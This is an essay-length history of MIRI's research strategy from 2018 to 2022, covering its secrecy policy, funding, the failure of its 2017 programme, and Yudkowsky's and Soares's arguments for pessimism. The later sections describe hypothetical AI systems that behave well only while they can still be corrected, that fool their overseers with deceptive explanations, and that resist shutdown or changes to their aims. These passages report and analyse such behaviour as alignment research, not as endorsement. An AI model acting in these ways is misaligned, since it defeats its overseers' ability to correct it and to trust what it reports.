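The safe one is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. Suppose a quantity lies somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1. An ordinary calculation of its square root might use 2 and give 1.414. Interval arithmetic gives the bounds 1.378 and 1.450, and the true square root must lie between them. The user learns how wrong the answer could be, but the calculation takes more work. Discovering interval arithmetic carries no risk of speeding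 up matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible and encourage the people building powerful AI to use them.

Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. Probability theory cannot by itself sort pictures of cats from other pictures, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. The mathematicians who worked out the odds in games of chance in the seventeenth century could not have foreseen the role their work would play in machine learning.

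Soares could not tell which of these a successful theory of alignment would resemble. He thought the consequences of a basic insight might take five or ten years to appear, so he favoured waiting, possibly for a very long time, before releasing one.

MIRI believed its ideas were too raw to be much use to anyone else, yet also that they might help other people build more powerful AI. Both can be true if the ideas become useful later. But then they might also become useful for safety, and early publication would give outsiders more time to find those uses. The danger outweighs this benefit only if capabilities researchers would do much more with MIRI's ideas than safety researchers would. There were far more capabilities researchers in 2018, but Soares himself said that they paid no attention to logical induction.

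### A worked example

MIRI put no figures on these risks. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show what the decision depends on. Let one point stand for some small, fixed reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Keeping a result private scores zero, and

value of publishing = help to outside safety researchers − (chance that the result speeds up capabilities × harm if it does)

Suppose publishing a result would give outside safety researchers 3 points of help, and speeding up capabilities would do 50 points of harm. MIRI should then publish if the chance of speeding up capabilities is below 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. A result like interval arithmetic might have a 2% chance of speeding them up. Publishing it would be worth 3 − (2% × 50) = 2 points on average, so MIRI should publish. A result like probability theory might have a 20% chance, which makes publishing worth 3 − (20% × 50) = −7 points,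 so MIRI should keep it private.

The answer also depends on how soon AGI arrives. Suppose the 20% applies if AGI is thirty years away. If it is five years away, hardly anyone has time to turn the insight into a more powerful system, and the chance might fall to 2%. Safety researchers also have less time, so the help might fall from 3 points to 2.

| Time until AGI | Help to outsiders | Chance of speeding up capabilities | Expected harm | Value of publishing |
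|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty years | 3 | 20% | 10 | −7 |
| Five years | 2 | 2% | 1 | +1 |

Someone who knows that AGI is five years away should publish, but someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should not, because the average of −7 and +1 is −3. With these numbers, MIRI would have to be more than 87.5% sure of the five-year case before publishing made sense. The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If it were 20 points instead of 50, publishing would be worth −1 in the thirty-year case and +1.6 in the five-year case. The average would then be +0.3, so MIRI should publish even if it thought the two cases were equally likely.

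How much publishing would help outsiders matters just as much, and MIRI thought it would help them very little. If that help is worth half a point and the harm is again 50, MIRI should keep private any result with more than a 1% chance of speeding up capabilities, including the one like interval arithmetic. MIRI could therefore favor privacy without thinking its work was very dangerous, as long as it thought almost nobody else could use it.

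The example also shows why MIRI might share a result with only a few people. Suppose that AGI is thirty years away, and that a handful of trusted researchers outside MIRI could provide 2 of the 3 points of help, with only a 2% chance that the insight reaches people who would use it to speed up capabilities. Sharing it with them is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point, which is better than either publication or silence. Soares wanted to keep this option open, and the policy let MIRI decide later whether to give a finding to the public, to other private safety groups, or to a project with good security and good intentions. Publication, by contrast, could not be undone. He acknowledged that waiting had drawbacks too, because other people would have less time to build on a result and might waste effort discovering it again.

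### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares expected the policy to make MIRI's work harder in five ways:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers, and to judge them by working with them.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and from researchers at other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting, so MIRI would find it harder to raise money.
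- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relations with other people.

MIRI hoped to offset some of the loss in recruitment, partly by meeting programmers in person at workshops. Soares was not very worried about slowing down outsiders. He expected MIRI to bear the other losses, in feedback, money and effort, in full.

These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting such a policy years earlier. By 2018 it thought it could accept them. Many other people were now doing outreach, unlike before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where prominent AI researchers met to discuss safety. MIRI also had more money, so it could lose some donors and carry on. It reported that it had raised about $4.3 million that year by late November and had enough in reserve for about a year and a half.

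Recruitment was a more awkward problem, because MIRI was trying to expand quickly. Donald Hobson, another commenter on Bensinger's post, pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would first read its existing work to learn the subject and find out whether they were any good at it. Hobson suggested putting rough notes online once MIRI was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would not need polished papers. This would have addressed MIRI's complaint about the time it takes to write things up, but not its fear that nobody can tell for years what is safe to publish.

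Losing outside feedback was probably the most serious drawback of keeping research private. MIRI could not use proofs and type checks to determine whether its concepts fitted real AI systems, so it needed the judgement of people who did not already share its approach. Soares expected the policy to speed up research significantly despite its drawbacks, but he did not explain how MIRI would notice if the faster research was going in the wrong direction.

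### Shorter timelines and the case for secrecy

Soares himself raised the objection that if AGI is near, a new theory has little time to change capabilities research, so MIRI has less to fear from publishing. MIRI had shortened its AGI timelines in 2017, so by this argument alone it should have worried less about publication in 2018 than in 2015, when it published nearly everything.

Soares replied that many people at MIRI considered short timelines at least plausible, but that there was much uncertainty and disagreement among them. He would not commit MIRI to a course that was safe only if AGI came soon. This answer is reasonable, since MIRI still took long timelines seriously and the worked example shows how even a strong suspicion that time is short may not justify publishing. But it holds only if the possible harm from publishing is large compared with the help it would give outsiders.

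Shorter timelines also make the research more urgent, which favours secrecy if secrecy saves time. But they also mean that the results have to reach AGI developers sooner. Soares planned to share MIRI's ideas once it could state them clearly, or earlier if a project came along that was committed to the common good, took security seriously and cared about this kind of research. MIRI had judged in 2017 that no existing project was adequate, so it might have to wait a long time for one to ask for its ideas.

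Even so, the policy follows from MIRI's stated beliefs that private research would go faster and carry less risk of harm, and that outsiders would lose little because they made little use of its work. If those beliefs are all true, secrecy is better than continuing to publish. MIRI also had the reserves to afford it. The belief that research would go faster is the weakest, because the evidence for it was the researchers' impression that they thought more freely in private.

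The argument applied to MIRI's kind of research, not to alignment research in general. A commenter named rk on Bensinger's post asked what people should do if they were unsure whether to believe MIRI or Paul Christiano, who thought it might be possible to align systems much like existing ones. The commenter suggested that the two views need not conflict. If AGI needs basic new insights into intelligence, people should be careful about sharing them. If it does not, researchers can openly publish ways to align systems built with existing methods. A supporter of MIRI's secrecy could therefore still want other groups to publish.

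### Hope for the research

When he announced the policy, Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion to pass its understanding on before anyone built AGI. He expected most of the good MIRI did to come from scenarios in which the research succeeded and produced a theory that people could teach, as they now teach calculus. Because MIRI later became known for its pessimism, people often read the policy as an early sign that it had given up on solving alignment, but the announcement does not support this reading.

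MIRI's fear of helping capabilities research depended on its hope that its own research would succeed. A theory can change how people build AI, as probability theory did, only after somebody works it out, so MIRI would have had much less reason to keep its work private if it had expected to fail.

MIRI's view of outreach was also the opposite of its view in 2023. Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence the field of machine learning or persuade anyone. He agreed that outreach could be very valuable, but thought it already made up most of the work motivated by concern about AGI. He wanted MIRI to take "a straight shot at the core research problems" instead. He also doubted that a larger field would help much with such problems, because some confusions can be resolved only after others and the work has to proceed in order. He believed that small groups had usually done this kind of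 work, and that their ideas spread quickly once they made sense. His example was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which let a fourteen-year-old skip arguments that had confused serious thinkers in 1998.

This view of how ideas spread gave MIRI a reason to put off explaining itself. It also made the research's success more important, because the rest of the field would gain very little from a private programme that failed.

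### Donors and researchers outside MIRI

The first reactions on LessWrong were mixed but mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace thought the policy sensible for a group that wanted to concentrate, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on three years of solitary work in the 1940s. Grothendieck believed those years had taught him to rely on his own judgement, while more brilliant students did beautiful work within limits that others had set. But Pace thought closed research was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field. Another commenter, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI system does, and expected to be frustrated if the work duplicated insights MIRI already had. TurnTrout still understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial.

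One longtime MIRI donor published an annual review of AI safety organisations to help others decide where to give. In December 2018 this donor stopped giving to MIRI, mainly because of its new policy of keeping research private by default, but also because MIRI already had a large budget and reserves.

The donor did not think secrecy was wrong, because some safety research may be too dangerous to publish and donors who insist on seeing everything may push researchers into releasing it. But an organisation can also have nothing to show because it has found nothing, because its members enjoy feeling that they have exciting secrets, or because it is doing something bad. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies, and donors who fund anyone who asks for their trust will eventually fund a charlatan. The donor suggested that a few large funders read the private work and tell the others whether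 it was worth supporting, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

When the donor returned to the subject a year later, some people defended MIRI. A researcher whom MIRI funded argued that people could still judge an organisation by the work it did publish. Another reader pointed out that very few outsiders had checked MIRI's research closely even when all of it was public, so secrecy had not reduced scrutiny much. That is true, but the little scrutiny MIRI did get had mattered. Open Philanthropy greatly increased its support in 2017 largely because logical induction impressed one reviewer, and results that MIRI kept to itself could not win support this way. The reader who made the point about scrutiny also relied on MIRI's yearly statements about how the research was going, and feared that without them outsiders might discover only years later that MIRI had lost faith in it.

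MIRI could have given donors some basis for judging its research while keeping its ideas private. An independent expert could have assessed the research in confidence, and MIRI could have said in advance what would count as success or failure. The announcement mentions neither possibility.

### Secrecy among colleagues

The harshest criticism came from Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in June 2017, more than a year before the formal policy, and described her time there in two posts in 2021. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that staff had told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. Taylor also said that people had discouraged her from publishing an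 estimate of when AGI would arrive, arguing that discussing the subject openly might bring AGI closer.

Taylor returned to this in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021); an infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. She wrote that colleagues constantly urged her to consider what might go wrong if she published something, but not what good it might do or what harm might come from concealing it. She thought MIRI put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace, which was a losing strategy on MIRI's own assumptions because others would keep building more powerful AI in the meantime.

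Taylor also argued that nobody could check whether the secrecy was justified. MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors because of what its research might achieve. But it withheld the information they needed to judge either the research or the danger of sharing it, so in practice they had to take the leaders' word for both. Donors had made the same complaint, but Taylor was an insider and still could not see enough.

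One of Taylor's examples was a misunderstanding that she and Soares could have cleared up in a few minutes if they had been able to discuss the details. She recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed for AGI probably already existed and that somebody only had to put them together. He would not say how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out for herself. She had a master's degree from Stanford, where she had studied machine learning, and thought the task was absurdly beyond her. Soares later replied that he had not meant that this was likely, and had not expected either of them to come up with a working design.

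Taylor had a psychotic breakdown in the autumn of 2017, some months after she left, and believed that MIRI's secrecy had contributed to it. In a comment on her first post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed this and mostly blamed drug use and a social circle outside MIRI, though he admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some points. Taylor rejected his explanation and named many influences besides MIRI. Nobody can settle the cause from these accounts. Her description of the rules is more useful as evidence about the policy, and others who were there could confirm or correct it.

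In his reply, Soares said he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. He recalled that they had regularly miscommunicated in the period before she left. On the rule against asking colleagues about their work, he remembered that several researchers had themselves wanted to do closed research and had then argued at length about what should be private. He told them to come to him if they were having trouble, hoping this would end the argument. Taylor remembered hearing about the rule from MIRI's leadership at a meeting. She had objected to it, and thought MIRI might then have changed it.

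Whoever started the rule, it was a poor one. It could hide little except the names of people with secret projects, and researchers could have protected the projects just as well by answering "I can't talk about that". MIRI later said that secrecy helped mainly by letting everyone inside speak freely, but this rule put barriers between colleagues. The 2018 policy corrected this on paper by letting researchers share ideas inside MIRI first and consider outsiders afterwards. Taylor had left by then, so her account doesn't cover whether MIRI worked that way in practice.

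## 2019–2020: growth, slow progress and the end of the programme

MIRI adopted its privacy policy in the middle of an expansion. At the end of 2017 it had set out to hire about ten researchers in two years. MIRI (2019) reported in that year's fundraising appeal that by December 2019 it had added eight and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the research team to 20. It planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021, but long before then its leaders gave up on the programme that the extra staff were supposed to speed up.

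### A larger team and budget

MIRI found most of its recruits through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of free four-and-a-half-day workshops. MIRI ran eight in 2018 and eight in 2019. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), one participant from the first year joined full time and four became interns. The new staff included Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, and Jeremy Schlatter, an engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Soares had expected secrecy to make recruitment harder, but MIRI came close to its hiring target.

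Spending grew faster than MIRI had planned. In 2017 it had forecast a budget of $3.5 million for 2019, but it spent about $6 million in 2019, mostly on salaries. In 2020 the cost of relocating staff and taking precautions against COVID-19 pushed spending slightly above $7.4 million, the top of the range MIRI had expected.

| Year | MIRI's spending | From Open Philanthropy | Year-end fundraiser |
|---|---|---|---|
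| 2017 | $2.1 million | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $1.4 million | $0.95 million |
| 2019 | about $6 million | $2.31 million | $0.6 million |
| 2020 | just over $7.4 million | $4.38 million | none |

The 2017 spending figure is the budget MIRI later reported for that year. The 2019 grant figure leaves out money that Open Philanthropy added in November.

By 2020 Open Philanthropy was paying for about 60% of MIRI's budget, while the year-end fundraiser had shrunk by three quarters in two years. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists possible reasons for the disappointing result, including low cryptocurrency prices, a change in US tax law and the privacy policy. Several donors had said they disagreed with the policy or could not judge the work without more publications. MIRI did not know how much each reason mattered. Soares had predicted such losses, and large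 grants more than made up for them.

Other funders gave smaller sums. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor donated $1.02 million in 2018. In April 2019 MIRI (2019) announced $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. In 2020 the initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000.

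### The funders' reasons

In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant, $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy over two years. Open Philanthropy gave hardly any new reasons for it, and its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. A committee of staff and outside advisers had set the amount. For the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy had set the amount by averaging the committee members' votes.

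Open Philanthropy explained its support for MIRI most fully in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). One reviewer's praise for logical induction had made it more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also liked how different the research was from other work on AI safety, and thought MIRI had been thoughtful about the subject for a long time. But it was still sceptical of the research because of most of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments.

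Open Philanthropy published these reasons a year before MIRI first described its new programme, and logical induction is part of Agent Foundations. So the public case for MIRI's largest grant was based on different research from the work MIRI was expanding. Committee members may have known more than Open Philanthropy published, but a vote total gave other donors no information about the private research.

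The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020. EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund April 2020 grants and recommendations* (2020) describes MIRI as hard to evaluate, partly because so much of its research was private. The fund relied on the team's track record, the quality of recent hires and the acceptance of a MIRI paper on decision theory by *The Journal of Philosophy*. One commenter objected that a single accepted paper in a couple of years is an extremely low bar, and another replied that the journal seemed to accept only about 5% of submissions. The paper also gave no evidence about the new programme, since MIRI had presented it at a workshop in 2017.

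### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

Outsiders knew about the private research mostly through MIRI's own reports, which became less confident each year. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though much slower than it would have liked. It blamed the slow pace partly on the usual difficulties of developing software.

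In the next report, in December 2019, Soares wrote that progress had been slower than expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" because he felt less confused each week than the week before. He described how he and his colleagues would stare at an obstacle for hours and then realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly. They might notice, for example, that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of how things can rank above or below one another. Separate pieces of their theory would then turn out to be the same, which simplified the whole. Soares was disappointed that this had taken so much of his time, as he had hoped for exciting results sooner. He still expected some "reasonably soon", and MIRI remained optimistic that more staff would mean faster progress.

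A year later, MIRI (2020) reported that it had made limited progress on the 2017 research directions, and Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

The two reports differ less than they seem to. In 2019 Soares was pleased with how much clearer his thinking had become but already unhappy about the lack of results. In 2020 he judged the project by its results and by how much time might be left. But he was wrong to forecast that exciting results would arrive soon, and MIRI was wrong to expect that it could keep expanding the programme productively. Feeling less confused was a poor guide to progress, since a researcher can become clearer about an idea that never produces useful results. Because the work was secret, few people outside MIRI could notice the problem.

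For 2018, Garrabrant predicted scores for MIRI's published research in five areas. The results fell short of his predictions in three areas and matched them in the other two. MIRI warned that these scores did not measure its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

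### What Soares meant by failure

Malo Bourgon wrote the December 2020 update, but the judgement that the programme had failed was Soares's. Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope of finding an alternative to gradient descent to keep the search as their main work. Nobody had shown that such an alternative was impossible, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. In its newsletter, MIRI said more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

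Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the theory might be wrong, or the subject might be very hard. If MIRI had carried it out badly, a better-run team could try the same idea again. If the theory was wrong, researchers should drop it, but they would learn little about other theories. The failure would be bad news for nearly everyone working on alignment only if the subject was very hard.

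His argument for stopping did not depend on knowing the cause. He thought the research was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI seemed and how hard alignment looked, so he argued that it was better to give up and look for a project with a real chance of affecting how people build the first AGI.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding if it gets all the time it needs. If it needs ten years, and there is an 80% chance that AGI is at least ten years away, it has an 8% chance of succeeding in time. If slow progress then shows that it needs twenty years, and there is only a 30% chance of having that long, its chance of success falls to 3%. A different plan that needs ten years and has a 5% chance of working if it gets them has a 4% chance of succeeding in time. MIRI should have rejected that plan at first but should now prefer it, even if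 its opinion of the original theory has not changed.

MIRI had no such plan yet. It was choosing between continuing the programme and searching for something better, and it pointed out that trying to save the programme would leave less time for the search. It still let some of its researchers try. Moving its main effort elsewhere was the right decision given what MIRI believed about its pace and its deadline, although it never said how slow the research had been or how much time it thought was left.

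After losing hope in its own programme, MIRI remained pessimistic about most proposals for alignment and said its next directions would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere. These views are at least consistent. If neural networks are too opaque to align, MIRI's failure to find a replacement does not make them easier to understand.

But the failure gave MIRI reason to reconsider the alternatives, even if they were no better than before. It had preferred its own long shot to work on neural networks because it thought such work had even less chance of success, and it had now lost most of its hope in the long shot. Soares had also been too optimistic about research he knew from the inside, which was a reason to be less certain about research he knew less well. MIRI did not discuss either point in the update.

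### The staff and the next plans

Some researchers left MIRI because it was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others stayed to try to rescue the 2017 directions or turned to different experiments. MIRI did not say how many did each.

In March 2020, the pandemic led MIRI to move most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many researchers lived and worked together in small groups. They felt they were testing ideas and changing course faster than before, and MIRI described dropping its 2017 research directions as the biggest such change. MIRI also began to consider leaving Berkeley permanently.

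MIRI said it might house a variety of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one after a period of exploration, reuse ideas from the 2017 programme in another form, or combine these options. All of them were alignment research. MIRI did not list policy or public communication, which became its main work less than three years later.

MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have firmer plans to show donors first. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, its next fundraiser was in 2025.

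### The public research

The verdict did not cover Agent Foundations. When one reader took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up its approach to the theory of agents, a staff member replied that MIRI was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017.

Much of what MIRI published in these years came from the older agenda. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, presented the whole agenda as a set of approaches to one unsolved problem, how to describe good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of its own environment. In 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent fixes in advance the boundary between the agent and its environment, and what passes between them, whereas in a Cartesian frame the boundary depends on how one chooses to divide the situation.

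Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. Agents much smaller than the world around them are often in this position. MIRI considered infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames its most interesting public work of 2020.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) argued that machine learning can produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one its developers trained it for. Evan Hubinger, who began the paper as a MIRI intern, wrote it with Garrabrant and three researchers from outside the institute. Garrabrant thought it explained the main difficulties of alignment about as well as *Embedded Agency* did. MIRI said that writing it had clarified its own thinking, and that it was "extremely happy" with the research other people had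 produced in response. Outsiders clearly got a good deal from the paper, although Soares had thought in 2018 that they got little from MIRI's papers.

### The missing post-mortem

Neither MIRI nor any of its former staff appears to have published a detailed account of what the programme tried and where it went wrong. Buck Shlegeris worked on it before he helped start Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a long conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he mentioned only in passing that MIRI had "kind of given up on" the big project he had been working on. He was much more specific about Redwood's own first project, saying he thought the team should have started with something that took a month and had a tangible result, so that mistakes would waste little time and they could learn from them quickly.

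A few other accounts suggest that MIRI's way of working may have been part of the problem. While still at MIRI, Kmett wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not suit working in private, because he needed much more outside feedback. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a later project in which the team talked to Soares for four hours a day, but only about one week in six. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have been better, but Soares found that more burdensome. A researcher who had worked on Agent Foundations with MIRI's support later criticised it as a poorly organised echo chamber that paid too little attention to existing research.

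This is weak evidence about the 2017 programme, because Kmett's work was mostly peripheral to it, Kwa was describing another project, and the third criticism was about MIRI in general. Together they make it a little more plausible that the programme was poorly executed, but they do not rule out that its theory was flawed or its subject very hard.

MIRI's reasons for secrecy could explain why it has not published the technical details, since Soares still thought the theory might be sound. But MIRI could have described how it organised the work, what it expected by each date and when it began to have doubts, without revealing any technical ideas. That would have helped other groups avoid the same mistakes and helped donors judge MIRI's next plan.

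Without such an account, the failure is very weak evidence about how hard alignment is. A small group was trying to replace the central method of modern AI within a few years, and most such attempts would fail even if alignment were only moderately difficult. Suppose 98% fail if alignment is extremely hard and 90% fail if it is not. Someone who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should then raise the probability that alignment is extremely hard from 50% to about 52%. The researcher who criticised MIRI's organisation thought many people had gone much further and taken MIRI's admission of defeat to mean that any approach resembling Agent Foundations was doomed, although the 2020 verdict was about a different programme.

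## 2021–2022: looking for another plan and explaining the pessimism

For two years after it gave up on the 2017 research directions, MIRI had no main programme. When a reader asked in 2022 how MIRI planned to solve alignment, a staff member answered that it did not currently have a plan. MIRI funded ideas that seemed even slightly hopeful, at MIRI or elsewhere, and intended to put all its resources into the first one that looked really promising, but it never found one. In the meantime, Yudkowsky and Soares explained at length why they expected AGI to kill everyone and why they did not expect governments to prevent it.

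### Money and smaller bets

MIRI had plenty of money. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes two gifts from the spring of 2021. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor required MIRI to spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024 and to keep the last $5.6 million for 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $4,378,159 without warning. Together the gifts would have covered more than two and a half years of spending at MIRI's 2020 rate.

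MIRI's yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, its highest between 2019 and 2023, to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest (MIRI, 2024). At the end of 2022 it had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets, according to *What is MIRI currently doing?* (Roko, 2024). In early 2020 its research team alone had been close to 20 people. MIRI started nothing large in these years, though it had the money to do so.

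Some of the older research continued. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced a major result by Scott Garrabrant called finite factored sets, a mathematical way to infer from statistical data which events come before others. A few researchers kept working along the lines of the 2017 programme. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research and other safety groups, and it often advised engineers who did not fit its unusual research to apply to Redwood.

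Yudkowsky had some machine learning ideas to try, but they required a fairly large project with staff he could trust and results that would stay private. He did not know where to find one. He had considered working with part of DeepMind or Anthropic, and had not ruled out Redwood.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

MIRI's most public attempt at another plan was to fund a dataset. In November 2021, it offered $1.2 million for help building the data needed to test whether a language model becomes easier to understand if people train it to write out its thoughts on the way to an answer (MIRI, 2021).

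MIRI chose text adventure games for the test. In these games a player types an action, and a "dungeon master" replies with what happens next. MIRI wanted authors to write whole games, including what the dungeon master was thinking before each reply, such as who was shouting in the next room, which characters knew about it, and what the player was probably wondering. These thoughts would be visible to programmers but not to players. Each game, or "run", would have about 1,000 steps, with about 250 words of thoughts per step. MIRI estimated that it needed about 100 runs, or 30 million words, and that each run would take a skilled author two months.

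MIRI then planned to retrain a large model such as GPT-3 to predict the dungeon master's next thought from the story so far, and then to predict the next piece of text from the story and that thought. Researchers could check whether the thoughts mattered by changing one and seeing whether the story changed to match. Even if it did, they still wouldn't know how the network had produced the thought. Chris Olah's Circuits research tried to answer that kind of question by looking inside networks, and MIRI had long thought that this research should get as much money as it could use well.

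Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depend on an AI's thoughts being readable. But several other researchers had proposed such plans, and he and Yudkowsky wanted to know how readable current systems' thoughts could be. They also hoped the prize would attract a leader. They believed MIRI's main limit, apart from the lack of a promising plan, was a shortage of people who could run a project and understand the idea behind it without constant supervision from Yudkowsky.

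The project might have made language models more capable as well as easier to read, so MIRI followed its privacy policy and first tried it in secret, in mid-2021. Progress was too slow, so it then publicly offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million to whoever could produce the next hundred. The larger prize came to $10,000 a run, or $5,000 for each month of skilled writing by MIRI's estimate, and it also had to cover the organiser's reward.

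By January 2022 one team had submitted part of a run, 266 steps long, that met MIRI's standard. MIRI closed the project in May 2024. Its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that the project had produced neither the dataset nor the leader, and that machine learning had moved on in the meantime. Other researchers had found in 2022 that large models would reason step by step in writing if a prompt showed them a few examples, without a special dataset. The experiment was reasonable, but MIRI was short of managers and had tried to fix this with a project that itself needed a lot of management.

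### The argument for pessimism

In autumn 2021 MIRI held a series of written conversations with researchers from other groups and published them almost unedited. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim" and thought hard work alone could not fix it. He hoped for a "miracle", meaning that his picture of the problem was wrong in some way. In June 2022 he gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which MIRI later republished with a new preface.

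Like MIRI's 2017 plan, Yudkowsky's argument starts from the need for a careful AGI project to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. He called this a "pivotal act". The project would gain little by keeping its own system weak and safe, because others would catch up within a few months or years. His example of a pivotal act was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. He did not recommend this, but thought it showed roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

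People could not check the plans of a system that powerful. If it designed DNA sequences that would build microscopic machines, for instance, no human could tell from the sequences what the machines would do. In the 2021 discussion, someone suggested that people could instead check explanations and proofs supplied by the system. Yudkowsky replied that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write explanations that fooled them, so they would need a reason to trust it before reading any.

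Developers would also have to succeed on what Yudkowsky called the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, and AI developers can do so with weak systems, but if a system strong enough to kill everyone fails, nobody is left to learn from it. Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from this. He did not think alignment was impossible, and said that with a hundred years and unlimited attempts researchers would work out which ideas were sound. He would have accepted even an AGI that carried out its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

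Because of this, developers have to train a system under safe conditions and rely on it to keep behaving well under dangerous ones. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect that it would not.

One reason for the pessimism is that training a system on a goal does not give it that goal. Soares had illustrated this danger in 2018 with the example of human evolution. *AGI Ruin* gives the example great weight because evolution is the only known case in which blind selection produced a general intelligence. Developers can see what a system does but not what goal it is pursuing, and a system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well as long as people can correct it.

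The other reason is that abilities may carry over to new situations better than goals do. If a system has false beliefs about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the beliefs. This pushes very different systems towards the same accurate ways of reasoning. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the developers' goal in every training example but departs from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky compared this to training a young AGI to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special cases. As the system grew more capable, it would work out how arithmetic fits together, and the exceptions would probably disappear. He expected a trained rule against manipulating people to disappear in much the same way.

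In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work really well in areas far from anything in their training, as humans came to reshape the world and chimpanzees did not. He called this moment the "sharp left turn", and expected the systems' abilities to carry over to the new areas but their alignment to break. In a second post that July, he reviewed other groups' research proposals and argued that most did not address this problem.

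Researchers also still didn't know how to build a capable AI that would let people shut it down. In MIRI's summary of the conversations, Soares compares a capable planner to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. To work well, the laser must refocus itself in fog and redirect itself when it meets a mirror. People who shut the system down are like the fog, and people who change its aims are like the mirror. Developers want the planner to overcome every obstacle except these two. That is an odd requirement, and MIRI had tried for years without finding a formula for it.

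The argument is strongest if one accepts its starting premise, that somebody must soon build a system powerful enough to stop all the others. Any one of these problems could then be fatal, and finding a mistake in Yudkowsky's account of one of them would not help much. But if weaker systems can make the world safer, or if there is more time, researchers can work on the problems one by one.

The claim about goals and abilities has the least evidence behind it. In the September conversations, Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind, objected that if Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence were as deep as he believed, it should have made some successful predictions in advance. Both agreed that they had only two cases to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Yudkowsky said that he allowed for this by being less confident than he would be about physics, and saw no point in refusing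 to draw conclusions. This is a good defence of holding the view, but it does little to justify the near certainty with which he often expressed it.

Some researchers have since argued that alignment will generalise further than capabilities, because recognising a good result is usually easier than producing one. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

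### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

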